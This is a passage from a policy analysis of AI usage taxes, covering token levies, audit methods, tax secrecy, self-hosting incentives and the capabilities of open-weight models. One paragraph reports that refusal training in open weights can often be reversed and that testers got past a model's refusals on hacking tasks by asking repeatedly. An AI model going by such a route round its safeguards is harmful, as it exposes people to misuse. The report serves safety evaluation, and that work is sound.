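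The cost of secure mode can be significant compared with the levy itself. Suppose a seller spends 50 cents of every dollar of sales on computing. If secure mode reduces throughput by 3%, the seller needs about 3% more chips, which costs 1.5 cents per dollar of sales, half as much as a 3% levy. With a 35% loss, the extra chips would cost 27 cents, nine times the levy. A government would therefore have reason to delay requiring secure mode until well-configured software was common, or to require it only of the largest sellers.

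The hardware is on sale, but parts of the system remain untested. Asad and Grunseid tested the speed of a single server with eight chips, but not its security. They also did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. Cai and colleagues point out that attestation requires trusting the chip manufacturer instead of the seller, and that a flaw in the hardware would undermine every record it signed.

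#### Receipts for every request

Signed token records have reached the prototype stage. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a system for requests that pass through several companies. The customer's software, the intermediary and the company that runs the model all sign a record as they hand over each request. An auditor then matches every request that the model company accepted to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. Secure hardware or a mathematical proof can provide evidence for the token count, and the company can postpone the proof until somebody orders an audit.

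Across five models, the system ran at 94% to 107% of its normal speed with signed receipts, which added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 false claims that carried valid signatures.

TokenProv comes closer than the other methods to what a tax office needs, because it can detect missing requests. If the model company leaves out a receipt, the intermediary can give the auditor its signed copy of the handover. This protection depends on somebody outside the company having a copy, and nobody does when a company runs its own model for its own staff. Attestation alone can't fill that gap, because it proves what happened on one machine but gives no information about machines the company did not declare.

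### Matching the buyer's figures with the seller's

Value added tax has long relied on records held by a second party. A business wants an invoice for the full amount of a purchase because it needs one to reclaim the tax it paid. If the seller leaves the sale off its return, the tax office can find the invoice in the buyer's records.

The economist Dina Pomeranz tested this mechanism in Chile, where value added tax is 19% and brings in about half of tax revenue. J-PAL's *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement* gives estimates of evasion before the study ranging from 12% to 27%. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz 2015) reports two randomised experiments covering more than 400,000 firms. In one, the tax authority sent letters announcing extra monitoring. The letters had less effect on sales that already left a paper trail, which suggests that the risk of discovery was already keeping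 firms honest about them. Closer enforcement also led firms' suppliers to pay more of the tax they owed.

That second result is useful for AI because a typical product has a chain of companies behind it. If the tax office audited the seller of a contract-review tool, the seller would produce its invoices from the model company to support its deductions. Those invoices would show the model company's sales.

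The United States has no value added tax, but businesses deduct the cost of tokens from their taxable profits, which gives them a similar reason to declare what they buy. If a buyer and a seller agree to hide a $100 sale, they avoid a 3% levy of $3, but the buyer loses a deduction worth $21 at the 21% corporate tax rate. If the seller has no taxable profit, like OpenAI and Anthropic at present, together they lose $18. A seller with taxable profits would save $21 in corporate tax by hiding the sale, so the pair would gain $3. The IRS could use buyers' records systematically only if Congress required businesses to report their AI purchases by seller, since ordinary corporate tax returns don't list every supplier.

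Matching also prevents a seller from overstating usage to the customer while understating it to the tax office. Suppose tokens cost $5 per million and the levy is 50 cents per million. If the seller has to give both the same figure, understating it by 10 million tokens saves $5 in tax but loses $50 in sales. Overstating it by 10 million earns $50 and adds only $5 in tax. The seller no longer has a reason to cheat the tax office but still has one to cheat the customer. Customers would therefore still need audits like those of Artola Velasco and Sun, and the tax office would collect slightly too much when those audits failed.

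### Where there is no invoice to match

J-PAL notes that final consumers, unlike businesses, have no incentive to ask for a receipt, because they can't deduct the tax. Matching therefore works best for sales to businesses, but Irwin and colleagues would exempt those sales and tax only final consumption. Matching could still help to enforce the exemption, because if a seller passed off consumer subscriptions as business sales, no business would have a record of buying them.

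Consumers usually pay by card or through an app store, so a company other than the seller also records the payment. That record is enough to check a percentage levy on subscriptions, but it does not include how many tokens a subscriber used. The next table lists the records that would exist outside the seller for different kinds of use.

| Use | Outside record of the money | Outside record of the tokens |
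|---|---|---|
| Business buys tokens directly | Buyer's accounts | Buyer's invoice |
| Consumer subscription | Card company or app store | None |
| AI included in office software | Buyer's accounts, for the whole package | None |
| Free chatbot | None from users | None |
| Developer's own research | None | None |

An invoice for bundled software confirms the total price but not how much of it was for AI. The seller could attribute $5 or $15 of a $30 package to the model, and the buyer would have no reason to object, because the whole $30 is deductible either way.

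For free and internal use, the tax office would have only the company's own logs and whatever it could infer from the company's chips and electricity use. Secure hardware could make those logs much harder to falsify, but only if it covered every machine the company used for inference. To enforce that, officials would need a reliable list of the company's chips, which is harder to compile for hardware outside the large clouds.

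## What usage records could show a safety regulator

If audits ensured that every company reported its usage accurately, a safety regulator who saw the figures would learn how much AI each company sold, but not who bought it, what the buyers did with it or which safeguards applied. A tax office has little reason to ask for those details, because it can calculate the tax without them.

### What a usage return would contain

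The rules in H.R. 10044 imply that a company's tax return would include its receipts from AI services, its dealings with affiliates and the market value of the tokens it processed. To work out that value, the company would need token counts for each model, since prices differ widely between models. Under the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, the company would also need to know each customer's country and whether the customer is an exempt business.

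| Field | Would the tax office need it? | Use to a safety regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Always | Identifies the company to question |
| Period | Always | Shows trends, if the periods are short |
| Value of sales | For a percentage tax | Little |
| Number of tokens | For a specific tax | Shows the scale of use |
| Model | If rates or market values differ by model | Shows how fast a more capable model spreads |
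| Customer's country | If the tax is due where the customer is | Shows which governments to warn |
| Customer | Rarely | Links an incident to a person or firm |
| Type of task | Rarely | Separates routine work from dangerous work |
| Number of agents | No | Shows how much work runs with little supervision |
| Safeguards in force | Only for a safety discount | Shows what the model should refuse |
| Internal use | Only if the levy covers it | Shows how heavily developers use AI to build AI |

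The tax on open-weight models in Casar's bill depends on whether a company uses them to reduce workforce costs, so collecting it would require some information about purpose. But that information would be of little use for safety. It would distinguish a call centre that lays off staff from one that doesn't, but not a vaccine laboratory from a laboratory making a pathogen.

### One customer's sudden rise

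Suppose a model company processes 300 trillion tokens a month, and one customer's use jumps from 1 billion tokens to 1 trillion (all invented figures). That thousandfold increase raises the company's total by only a third of one percent. At the growth rate in Bain's figures, the total would rise by about 15%, or 46 trillion tokens, that month anyway, so the customer's jump would not stand out in the total.

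At $5 per million tokens, the customer's monthly bill is $5 million and a 3% levy on it is $150,000. The tax office would have no reason to look further. It would also get the figures late. PolicyRisk describes the tax in H.R. 10044 as annual, so the company would not report a jump that occurred in March until it filed its return the following year.

The same trillion tokens could have very different explanations, and the records that would help to distinguish them are not tax records.

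| What happened | Records that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The customer launched a popular product | Number of end users, requests that follow the time of day |
| A thief is using the customer's account | New login locations, changed payment details |
| A rival is collecting answers to train its own model | Unusually varied questions with little follow-up |
| An agent is stuck in a loop | The same request repeated thousands of times |
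| Many agents are attacking computer networks | Type of task, number of agents, requests that the safeguards blocked |

The model company could collect all of these records and suspend the account the same day, so a regulator would gain more from requiring the company to investigate and report such jumps than from a better tax return. The rule would need a minimum size as well as a growth rate. Otherwise, a student who went from 1,000 tokens to a million would also trigger a report.

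### Compute providers as record keepers

Governments could also get records from compute providers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that these providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as banks verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Providers would keep records, verify what customers declared, help secure customers' models and, if necessary, cut off a customer who broke the rules. Irwin and colleagues built their audit on this idea.

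Compute providers already know who rents their chips, which hardware each customer uses and for how long. Heim and colleagues found that billing records are very hard for customers to falsify. Providers also monitor electricity use and traffic between machines, and some monitor how busy each chip is, but providers normally can't see a customer's code or data.

A provider can use these records to estimate how much computing a customer used and whether the customer was training a model or running one. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten types of AI workload with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, there may be too many false alarms for a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, including ten training runs that customers should have declared but didn't. If the software catches all ten but also wrongly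 flags 5% of the legitimate jobs, it produces about 510 reports, 98% of them false alarms. Heim and colleagues would therefore combine the software with customers' declarations and follow-up questions.

The compute provider could not explain the trillion-token customer's usage, because its own customer is the model company. It would only see that the model company's chips were slightly busier. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models. Their proposal is more useful when someone rents chips directly and runs an open-weight model on them. It also covers training and internal research, which a tax on sales misses.

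Like the token audits, the proposal is weaker when the compute provider and the AI developer are one firm or close partners. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection for those cases. Customers could also divide their work among several providers. Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer of a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to keep each part of a training run below a well-chosen threshold, which is hard to arrange. Inference is much easier to divide because users' requests do not depend on each other.

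### Reporting duties in 2026

Governments have so far paid more attention to how companies train models than to how much people use them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when the training of a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must also report serious incidents, and regulators can request documents on the computing and energy used in training. The Commission can also consider the number of users when it decides whether a model below the threshold needs the stricter rules that apply above it. It presumes that a model has a large reach if it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

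A separate EU rule covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Since 2024 their operators have had to report energy consumption, data traffic and the use of waste heat, among other things. These reports do not separate AI from other computing.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have given compute providers part of the role that Heim and colleagues proposed. Providers were to report large computing clusters and any foreign customer who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rules on reporting foreign customers.

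California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The biggest companies must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover internal use, which most tax returns would omit, but they describe its risks rather than its volume.

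South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in effect since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to report on how they manage risks. China requires companies to file generative AI services with its internet regulator if the services are open to the public and could influence public opinion. None of these laws requires a regular count of tokens, so a levy would give regulators new, though limited, information.

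### Tax secrecy

If the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) noticed something alarming in a return, it could not simply pass it on to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* (section 6103) requires officials to keep tax returns confidential unless the tax code authorises disclosure. Under a companion section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Unauthorized disclosure of information*, an official who deliberately leaks a return can go to prison. Journalists and researchers can't get round the rule with a freedom of information request either, according to *26 U.S.C. 6103*, a notice from TTB, the federal bureau that taxes alcohol and tobacco.

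The IRS can share returns with other federal officials for tax administration, but that does not cover AI safety. Although H.R. 10044 would have the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, help write the tax rules, that alone would not entitle CAISI to read the returns. The law also allows disclosure for other purposes, such as enforcing child support and warning the police of an imminent danger to life, but a high token count is little evidence of such a danger.

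Congress could add an exception for AI safety, but AI companies would have a reason to report as little as possible if their tax returns could lead to a safety investigation. Bookmakers had a similar reason to withhold information under the federal tax on betting. They had to register with the tax office even where their business was illegal, and the office made the registrations available to prosecutors. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not punish a gambler who refused to register for fear of incriminating himself. Congress later restricted the use of betting tax records, and the IRS still lists them among those with stricter rules. AI companies could not rely on the 1968 ruling, because corporations have no right against self-incrimination.

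#### Designing around it

Section 6103 restricts the officials who handle a tax return but leaves the company that files it free to share the same information. Congress could therefore require companies to send a separate report directly to the safety regulator, with whatever data the regulator needed and as often as necessary. The regulator could not normally compare this report with the tax return, but a taxpayer can consent to disclosure, so Congress could make consent a condition of any tax discount for safer models.

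Officials can also publish totals that do not identify any taxpayer, and these can be valuable to economists. Michigan Public reports that Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users on OpenRouter into a measure of AI consumption, and studied which companies' share prices moved with it. National totals would cover far more than OpenRouter's 2% of global use. But the trillion-token customer would be even harder to spot in a national total than in one company's tax return.

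Publishing total token sales could also reveal a company's sales to its rivals. If the published total for two companies was 500 trillion tokens and one of them had sold 300 trillion, it would know that the other had sold 200 trillion. Statistical agencies often withhold figures when a few firms dominate an industry, as a few firms do in AI.

A joint registry would let companies report once, to a body outside the tax office. The registry would send the sales figures to the IRS and the information on customers and safeguards to the safety regulator. Section 6103 would not prevent the registry from sharing these reports, because they would not be tax returns, but it would prevent the IRS from sharing what it found in its own audits. If auditors discovered that a company had hidden a tenth of its usage, they could correct the tax bill but not the registry, unless Congress wrote an exception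 for that too.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A tax return that contains only totals for each model exposes no individual user. The information needed to explain a suspicious customer's activity is much more sensitive, because recording even the type of task requires a person, or more likely another AI model, to examine what people write. A government can also use records for purposes other than the one they were collected for. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

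As a compromise, the model company could keep the detailed records, hand them over only under a legal order, and regularly report totals for each type of task. It could name only customers above a threshold, such as $1 million of use a month, which would exclude almost all private individuals. But large users are not necessarily the dangerous ones. The person in the earlier example who needed 5,000 tokens of advice to finish a biological weapon would not be named.

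Companies have their own reasons for secrecy, since anyone who saw both the value and the number of tokens sold could calculate the average price. On the standard mix of tokens used earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $5.74 per million at list prices. If a return showed an average of $5.00 for a large customer with that mix, a competitor would know that Anthropic had given it a discount of about 13%. A safety regulator doesn't need the price, so a separate report could leave it out.

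### Would a reporting duty work better without a tax?

If safety is the only goal, a reporting duty has a clear advantage over a levy, because a company does not pay more when it reports more. OpenAI already volunteers some figures on internal use, including that its median researcher uses $2,400 of tokens a day at list prices. If 1,000 researchers (an invented number) each used that much for 250 days, the total would be $600 million. Under a 3% levy that covered internal use, the published figure could be used to justify a tax bill of $18 million. OpenAI would then have a reason to stop publishing it, or to value the tokens at production cost instead of list price.

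A reporting requirement with no tax attached can also cover free services and internal research without anyone having to value the tokens. It can require a report within days of an incident, and it does not make harmless uses more expensive.

On the other hand, a tax comes with auditors, penalties and reports from third parties. Faivre and Cen note that tax authorities already hold records on many AI companies that they can compare with new filings. A new safety regulator would have to build much of this from scratch. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that third-party reports, such as those from employers on wages and brokers on share sales, make tax evasion easier to detect and more costly.

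But those third parties usually owe no tax on the income they report, so they have little to gain by understating it. Large buyers and independent compute providers would likewise have little to gain by understating AI use, and Congress could require reports from them without imposing a levy.

The choice between a levy and a plain reporting duty may depend on what can pass the US Senate. Budget reconciliation lets a tax pass by a simple majority, but under the Byrd rule, senators can remove provisions that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. A plain reporting duty would therefore usually need 60 votes. A levy and the reports needed to collect it could pass with 51, but questions about agents and safeguards might be removed.

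If Congress passed a levy, it could tax internal use at a rate of zero. Companies would have to report that use, and the IRS could audit it, but reporting it honestly would not raise their taxes. Section 6103 would still keep the figures from the safety regulator, and companies might understate them anyway if they expected a later Congress to raise the rate.

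## Avoidance through open-weight models, private hardware and foreign servers

A usage levy applies to tokens sold or to machines that officials know about. A company can therefore cut its tax by running a downloaded model itself (self-hosting) or by moving the sale or the server to another country. Economists call it leakage when a taxed activity moves to places or forms that the tax does not cover.

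### The volume at which self-hosting pays

Self-hosting replaces a price per token with a large fixed cost. Let *F* be the yearly cost of the hardware and the staff who look after it, *p* the market price per million tokens, *t* the levy on bought tokens and *c* the company's own running cost per million, mainly electricity. Buying *Q* million tokens a year costs (*p* + *t*) × *Q*, and producing them costs *F* + *c* × *Q*. The two are equal when

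*Q* = *F* / (*p* + *t* − *c*).

The next table uses invented values of $500,000 for *F*, $3 for *p* and $1 for *c*. It assumes that sellers pass on the whole levy and that self-hosted tokens are untaxed.

| Levy | Saving per million tokens | Break-even volume a year | Cost of buying that volume, before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | 250 billion | $750,000 |
| 10% | $2.30 | 217 billion | $652,000 |
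| 50 cents per million | $2.50 | 200 billion | $600,000 |

The levy changes the behaviour only of companies whose usage falls between the old and new break-even volumes. A company that uses 300 billion tokens a year would self-host anyway, and one that uses 100 billion would keep buying tokens. The firm in the first section uses about 8 billion a year. At the average price it pays, $5 per million, it would need to use 125 billion a year to break even on self-hosting without a levy.

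The levy encourages self-hosting more when the market price is close to the company's own running cost. If competition pushed *p* down to $1.20, self-hosting would save money only above 2.5 trillion tokens a year. A levy of 50 cents would lower that threshold to 714 billion.

Renting chips also makes companies more responsive to the levy. If a company rents by the hour, so that *F* falls to $50,000 but *c* rises to $2.50, the 50-cent levy cuts its break-even volume from 100 billion tokens to 50 billion. But the compute provider has a record of the rental.

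Uneven demand, by contrast, raises the break-even volume. A model company can use its chips at night to serve customers in other time zones, while a company that runs its own chips for staff who all work office hours pays for chips that sit idle overnight. If it needs twice as many chips to cover its busiest hours, and chips make up $300,000 of *F*, its fixed cost rises to $800,000 and its break-even volume to 400 billion tokens.

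### How far behind open-weight models are

The formula treats a self-hosted token as equal to a bought one. But the most capable models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through a service the developer controls, and the best open-weight models are some months behind.

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports longer lags for two narrower skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, measures hacking ability.

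| What the test measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI, July 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests. But the size of the lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public questions because developers can prepare a model for them. A company with unusual work should probably expect the longer lag.

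The lag may not matter much for ordinary work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By contrast, it says DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 did no economically valuable work, despite attracting enormous attention.

#### What they cost

Open-weight models are usually cheaper. Tunguz compared prices in July 2026, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

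AISI compared pairs of models with similar hacking ability, using their developers' advertised prices. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Models | Simulated attack using 100 million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | About $85 | $12.50 |
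| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These prices are for using a hosted model and include the host's hardware, so they are of little use for estimating *F* or *c*. A 10% levy on only Opus 4.6 would add $1.52 to its cost per task, raising it to $16.69, but GLM-5.2 was already 60% cheaper. A company that still pays for Opus presumably has other reasons, such as quality or convenience, so the levy would seldom make it switch. The levy is more likely to matter where prices are closer, as in Tunguz's median comparison, where it would widen a 15% gap to about 23%.

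A quality penalty can be added to the break-even formula as an extra running cost. Suppose employees spend $1 more per million tokens correcting the open-weight model's mistakes. The break-even volume doubles to 500 billion tokens, and the 50-cent levy lowers it to 333 billion. A better model that halved the penalty would also lower it to 333 billion, without any levy. Since open-weight models improve every few months, leakage could grow even if the tax rate stayed the same.

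### What a provider's monitoring is worth

A company that switches from a closed model to a downloaded one can avoid the developer's safety controls as well as the tax. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, screen requests, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI explains that once the weights are public, nobody can apply these measures to every copy. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

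Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. But CAISI found the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so the most dangerous capabilities are still mostly behind a provider's safeguards.

Attackers who switch to open-weight models would do so mainly to avoid a provider that might report them, which matters far more to them than saving $100 from a 10% levy on $1,000 of computing. A levy could, however, push ordinary companies to host their own models. They would then lose the provider's monitoring, which helps protect them against a thief with a stolen password, a dishonest employee or an agent that exceeds its instructions. A self-hosting company can install its own monitors, but these cover only its own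 traffic, while a provider can recognise a pattern from other customers.

Private hosting also has security advantages. Data need not leave the building, and nobody can change or withdraw the model without warning. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The article also says that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly do not cover open-source models. Moving work to such models therefore also takes it outside these reviews.

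### Three rules for downloaded models

Legislators could exempt open-weight models, tax the companies that deploy them, or tax the chips and data centres that run every model. The next table applies each rule to the earlier example, where a company compares a closed model at $3 per million tokens with a downloaded one.

| Rule | Tax per million bought | Tax per million self-hosted | Break-even volume |
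|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | None | None | 250 billion |
| Cuban's exemption, at his ceiling | 50 cents | None | 200 billion |
| H.R. 10044, model reduces workforce costs | 9 cents | 6 cents | 246 billion |
| H.R. 10044, any other use | 9 cents | None | 239 billion |
| Equal tax on all computing | 50 cents | 50 cents | 250 billion |

The 6 cents in the third row is 2% of the $3 market value, because a company that runs the model for its own use has no receipts to tax at 3%.

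#### Exempting them

Cuban intends the exemption to limit innovation as little as possible, according to Digital Today. It is also the easiest rule to enforce, since the tax office never has to look for private machines.

Officials would still have to decide which models count as open. Epoch AI's data separate models that anyone may use freely from those whose licences restrict use, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B. A law would have to specify whether a model counts as open if its licence forbids commercial use. It would also need a rule for a company that modifies an open-weight model, keeps the changes secret and sells access to the result.

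The exemption is worth a lot to users of cheap models. A specific levy of 50 cents per million tokens would add $50 to the cost of the 100-million-token attack simulation. If the levy covered DeepSeek V4-Pro, its bill would rise from $1.19 to $51.19. With the exemption, only the closed models become more expensive, and Opus 4.6 would cost 2.9 times as much as GLM-5.2 for the simulation, up from 1.8 times.

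Luckey objects that a token tax is "just a tax on U.S. companies" and would make foreign models more attractive. Cuban's exemption strengthens that objection, because an American firm could run GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, all developed by Chinese companies, without paying the tax.

For safety, exemption is the worst of the three rules because it rewards customers for leaving monitored services and makes publishing weights, which is irreversible, more profitable. However, a developer with an exclusive and popular model would probably still pay the tax. A company with $1 billion of sales could avoid $100 million in tax under a 10% levy by publishing its model, but every rival could then host the same model and compete for those sales.

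#### Taxing the company that deploys the model

Under H.R. 10044, the tax on a company's use of a downloaded model would be fairly easy to calculate, because several hosts usually sell access to the same model and their prices can be used to value the tokens. It would be much harder to prove that the company uses the model to reduce workforce costs and therefore owes the tax.

Suppose an insurer has 200 claims handlers and its caseload grows by half. It installs a downloaded model and hires nobody. Its wage bill is unchanged, but it has avoided hiring 100 people, and its wages per claim have fallen by a third. Whether it has reduced workforce costs depends on what officials compare its wages with. An employer could also wait for people to retire, or lay people off a year before installing the model.

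Congress is considering bills that would produce some evidence. Osmonbekov reports that Jacobs, one of Casar's co-sponsors, has another bill that would make large employers disclose layoffs related to AI, and that a bipartisan Senate bill would improve federal tracking of them. But if employers were taxed for layoffs they blamed on AI, they would have a reason to blame something else.

The tax owed may be too small to justify a dispute. A company that ran 100 billion tokens a year, with a market value of $3 per million, would owe 2% of $300,000, or $6,000. The government could easily spend more than that on a single audit of why the company laid people off.

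The bill might also apply to some self-hosting companies because they modify the models they use, since PolicyRisk lists firms that modify foundation models among those liable. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model to its own records could therefore be liable, even if it employs as many people as before. Rep. Greg Casar mentions only the workforce test for open-weight models, so the Treasury's rules would have to decide whether modifying a model is enough to make a company liable.

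As the table shows, this rule hardly changes the incentive to self-host, mainly because its rates are low. The workforce test is also a poor indicator of danger, as noted earlier.

#### Taxing chips and data centres

An equal tax on all computing doesn't change the volume of use at which running a model becomes cheaper than buying access to one. A company pays the tax whether it runs the model itself or buys from a provider, so the tax gives it no reason to leave a monitored service. But the tax doesn't add any monitoring of people who use open-weight models.

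The current proposals would not tax all computing, however. Wyden's white paper exempts small in-house IT departments and sets a minimum taxable amount for the largest operators, which leaves a gap between them. Suppose a retailer has $500 million of AI servers that only its own staff use. It may be too large for the exemption, but it sells no computing, so it has no receipts to tax. It is also far below the $25 billion asset threshold that the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff suggest for the minimum. It would owe nothing unless it met the separate test for companies that spend $2 billion a year on data centre services.

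Salinas's electricity tax applies only above 1 megawatt. If a server with eight AI chips drew 10 kilowatts including cooling (an invented figure), a company could run 99 servers on one site without reaching the threshold.

Lower thresholds would catch more companies but would eventually cover home computers too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier AI within a year. A finance ministry can ignore home computers because the tax on each would be tiny, but a safety regulator can't assume that the models running on them are harmless.

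### A registry of chips

Irwin and colleagues treat self-hosting as an open problem for their token tax, since a company that hosts its own model uses no separate compute provider. They start from a proposal by Sastry and colleagues (2024) for an international registry of advanced AI chips, which would show who can train and run frontier models. They recommend research on whether such a registry is feasible, mechanisms in the chips that would help track them, and secure hardware that could verify how their owners use them.

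A registry alone would show how many chips a company has but not how many tokens it produces. The H100 chip in the earlier test would produce 3.7 billion tokens in a year if it handled one request at a time, or 31 billion if it handled 64 at once. At 50 cents per million tokens, the levy on that chip would be about $1,800 in the first case and $15,300 in the second.

Officials could instead charge a flat fee per registered chip. The fee would be simple to enforce but, like a tax on reserved capacity, would not grow with use. It would also encourage companies to use their chips more fully, perhaps by renting out idle time.

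To work, the registry would need to include chips already sold and track each one through resale. It would also have to cover many countries, or a company could put its machines in a country without a registry. Electricity reports could help find large undeclared sites. A Senate bill from July, U.S. Congress' *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would require data centre operators to report their electricity and water use.

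The registry would mainly be useful for safety, because a regulator could use it to identify which organisations to ask about the models they run. Like usage reports, it would probably be more complete if it were not linked to a tax.

### Where the server is, or where the customer is

Suppose an American company uses a data centre in Norway to answer a question from a customer in France. A tax on data centres would give the revenue to Norway. Under the destination principle, which taxes a service where the customer is, the revenue would go to France. Both countries would tax the answer if Norway taxed servers and France taxed customers, but neither would if Norway taxed customers and France taxed servers.

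Wyden's excise applies only to data centres in the United States. Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy would have the same limit, and it would grow with the size of the centre (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A company could avoid either tax by serving American customers from data centres abroad. It would have no physical product to ship, and the extra fraction of a second that the distance adds rarely matters to someone waiting for a long answer.

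In the Tax Foundation analysis *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson warn that a tax that leaves out foreign data centres could drive investment overseas. They point out that a low tax on receipts can be a high tax on profit. If a centre takes in $100 and keeps $10, a 4% tax on receipts takes 40% of its profit. If it keeps only $2, the tax is twice its profit. The incentive to move is therefore stronger than a "low single-digit rate" suggests, unless the operator can pass the tax on to its customers.

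#### Do companies move to avoid tax?

The warning by Lautz and colleagues is a prediction that does not rest on observed relocations. Senator Mark Warner's related bill would stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment at once. Lautz and colleagues use their model to estimate that the bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run, which does not suggest a large exodus. But the bill only changes the timing of deductions, so a permanent tax on receipts could have a larger effect.

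Irwin and colleagues accept that high taxes influence where innovative firms settle, citing a study by Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016). That study is about the migration of inventors, who take their skills and future patents with them. Its findings matter for where AI companies do research, but they are weak evidence on whether a company would put its servers abroad to avoid a 2% charge.

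Wyden's staff think America's lead in data centres, along with obstacles unrelated to tax, may prevent much avoidance. That is plausible for existing centres, because nobody can move a building or its power supply. But new centres are easier to place abroad, and the companies Wyden wants to tax are building a great many.

If a tax is based on the customer's location, the location of the servers largely stops mattering. An American company owes the same tax on its French sales whether its servers are in Norway, Texas or Paris, and can avoid it only by giving up its French customers. Irwin and colleagues consider this one of the token tax's two main advantages. They contrast it with profits, which multinational companies can shift to low-tax countries by assigning their software and patents to affiliates there.

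### How value added tax reaches imports

About 170 countries have a value added tax, according to Bloomberg Government, and many already use it to tax digital services from abroad. The European Union's rules show how a usage levy could also apply to AI services from abroad.

A foreign seller charges a consumer the VAT rate of the consumer's country and pays the tax to the authorities there or through a shared EU system. A German pays 19% on a chatbot subscription and a Hungarian pays 27%, wherever the servers are. Sellers generally need two consistent pieces of evidence of the customer's location, such as a billing address and the location of the internet connection.

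When a foreign company sells to a business, the seller charges no value added tax (VAT) and the buyer declares it instead. A French manufacturer that buys €100 of tokens from the United States declares €20 of VAT, at the French rate of 20%, and normally deducts the same €20 on the same return. The purchase therefore raises no revenue until the manufacturer sells its own products. Most financial services are exempt from VAT, so a bank usually can't deduct the €20 and bears the cost itself.

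A usage levy on business customers could copy the first step without the deduction. At a 3% rate, the American buyer of $1 million of foreign tokens would owe $30,000 if the seller had not already paid the levy. If the buyer did not report the purchase but deducted its cost from taxable profit, the deduction would leave a record for an auditor, as it does with domestic purchases.

This arrangement partly answers Luckey's objection, because a Chinese company that sold tokens to Americans would owe the same levy as OpenAI. The objection would still apply to downloaded Chinese models and to any foreign seller too small or remote for the tax office to pursue.

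Irwin and colleagues would tax only AI companies with revenue above a set amount, to protect small domestic firms. If the threshold were $10 million of sales, a foreign group selling $30 million to Americans could avoid $3 million of tax at a 10% rate by dividing the business among four companies with sales of $7.5 million each. To prevent this, the law would have to count the sales of affiliated companies together, as most laws with such thresholds do.

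Consumers can hide their location with a VPN and a foreign payment card, though few would bother for the small saving on a subscription. Free foreign chatbots are a larger gap in the tax because they take no payment.

### What still escapes

Customer-based taxes depend on knowing who the customer is, and a multinational company can choose which of its subsidiaries signs the contract. Suppose an American bank's Singapore subsidiary buys $50 million of tokens for the whole group, and staff in the United States use 80% of them. A 3% American levy would raise $1.2 million from this purchase if it were based on where the tokens are used, but nothing if it were based on the billing address.

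The tax office could require the group to split its bill according to where its users are, which login records usually show. It could also look for payments within the group. If the subsidiary charges its American parent $40 million for the parent's share, the parent's accounts will show a payment abroad. But the subsidiary may invoice this as "technology services" and combine the charge for tokens with charges for software, support and staff time.

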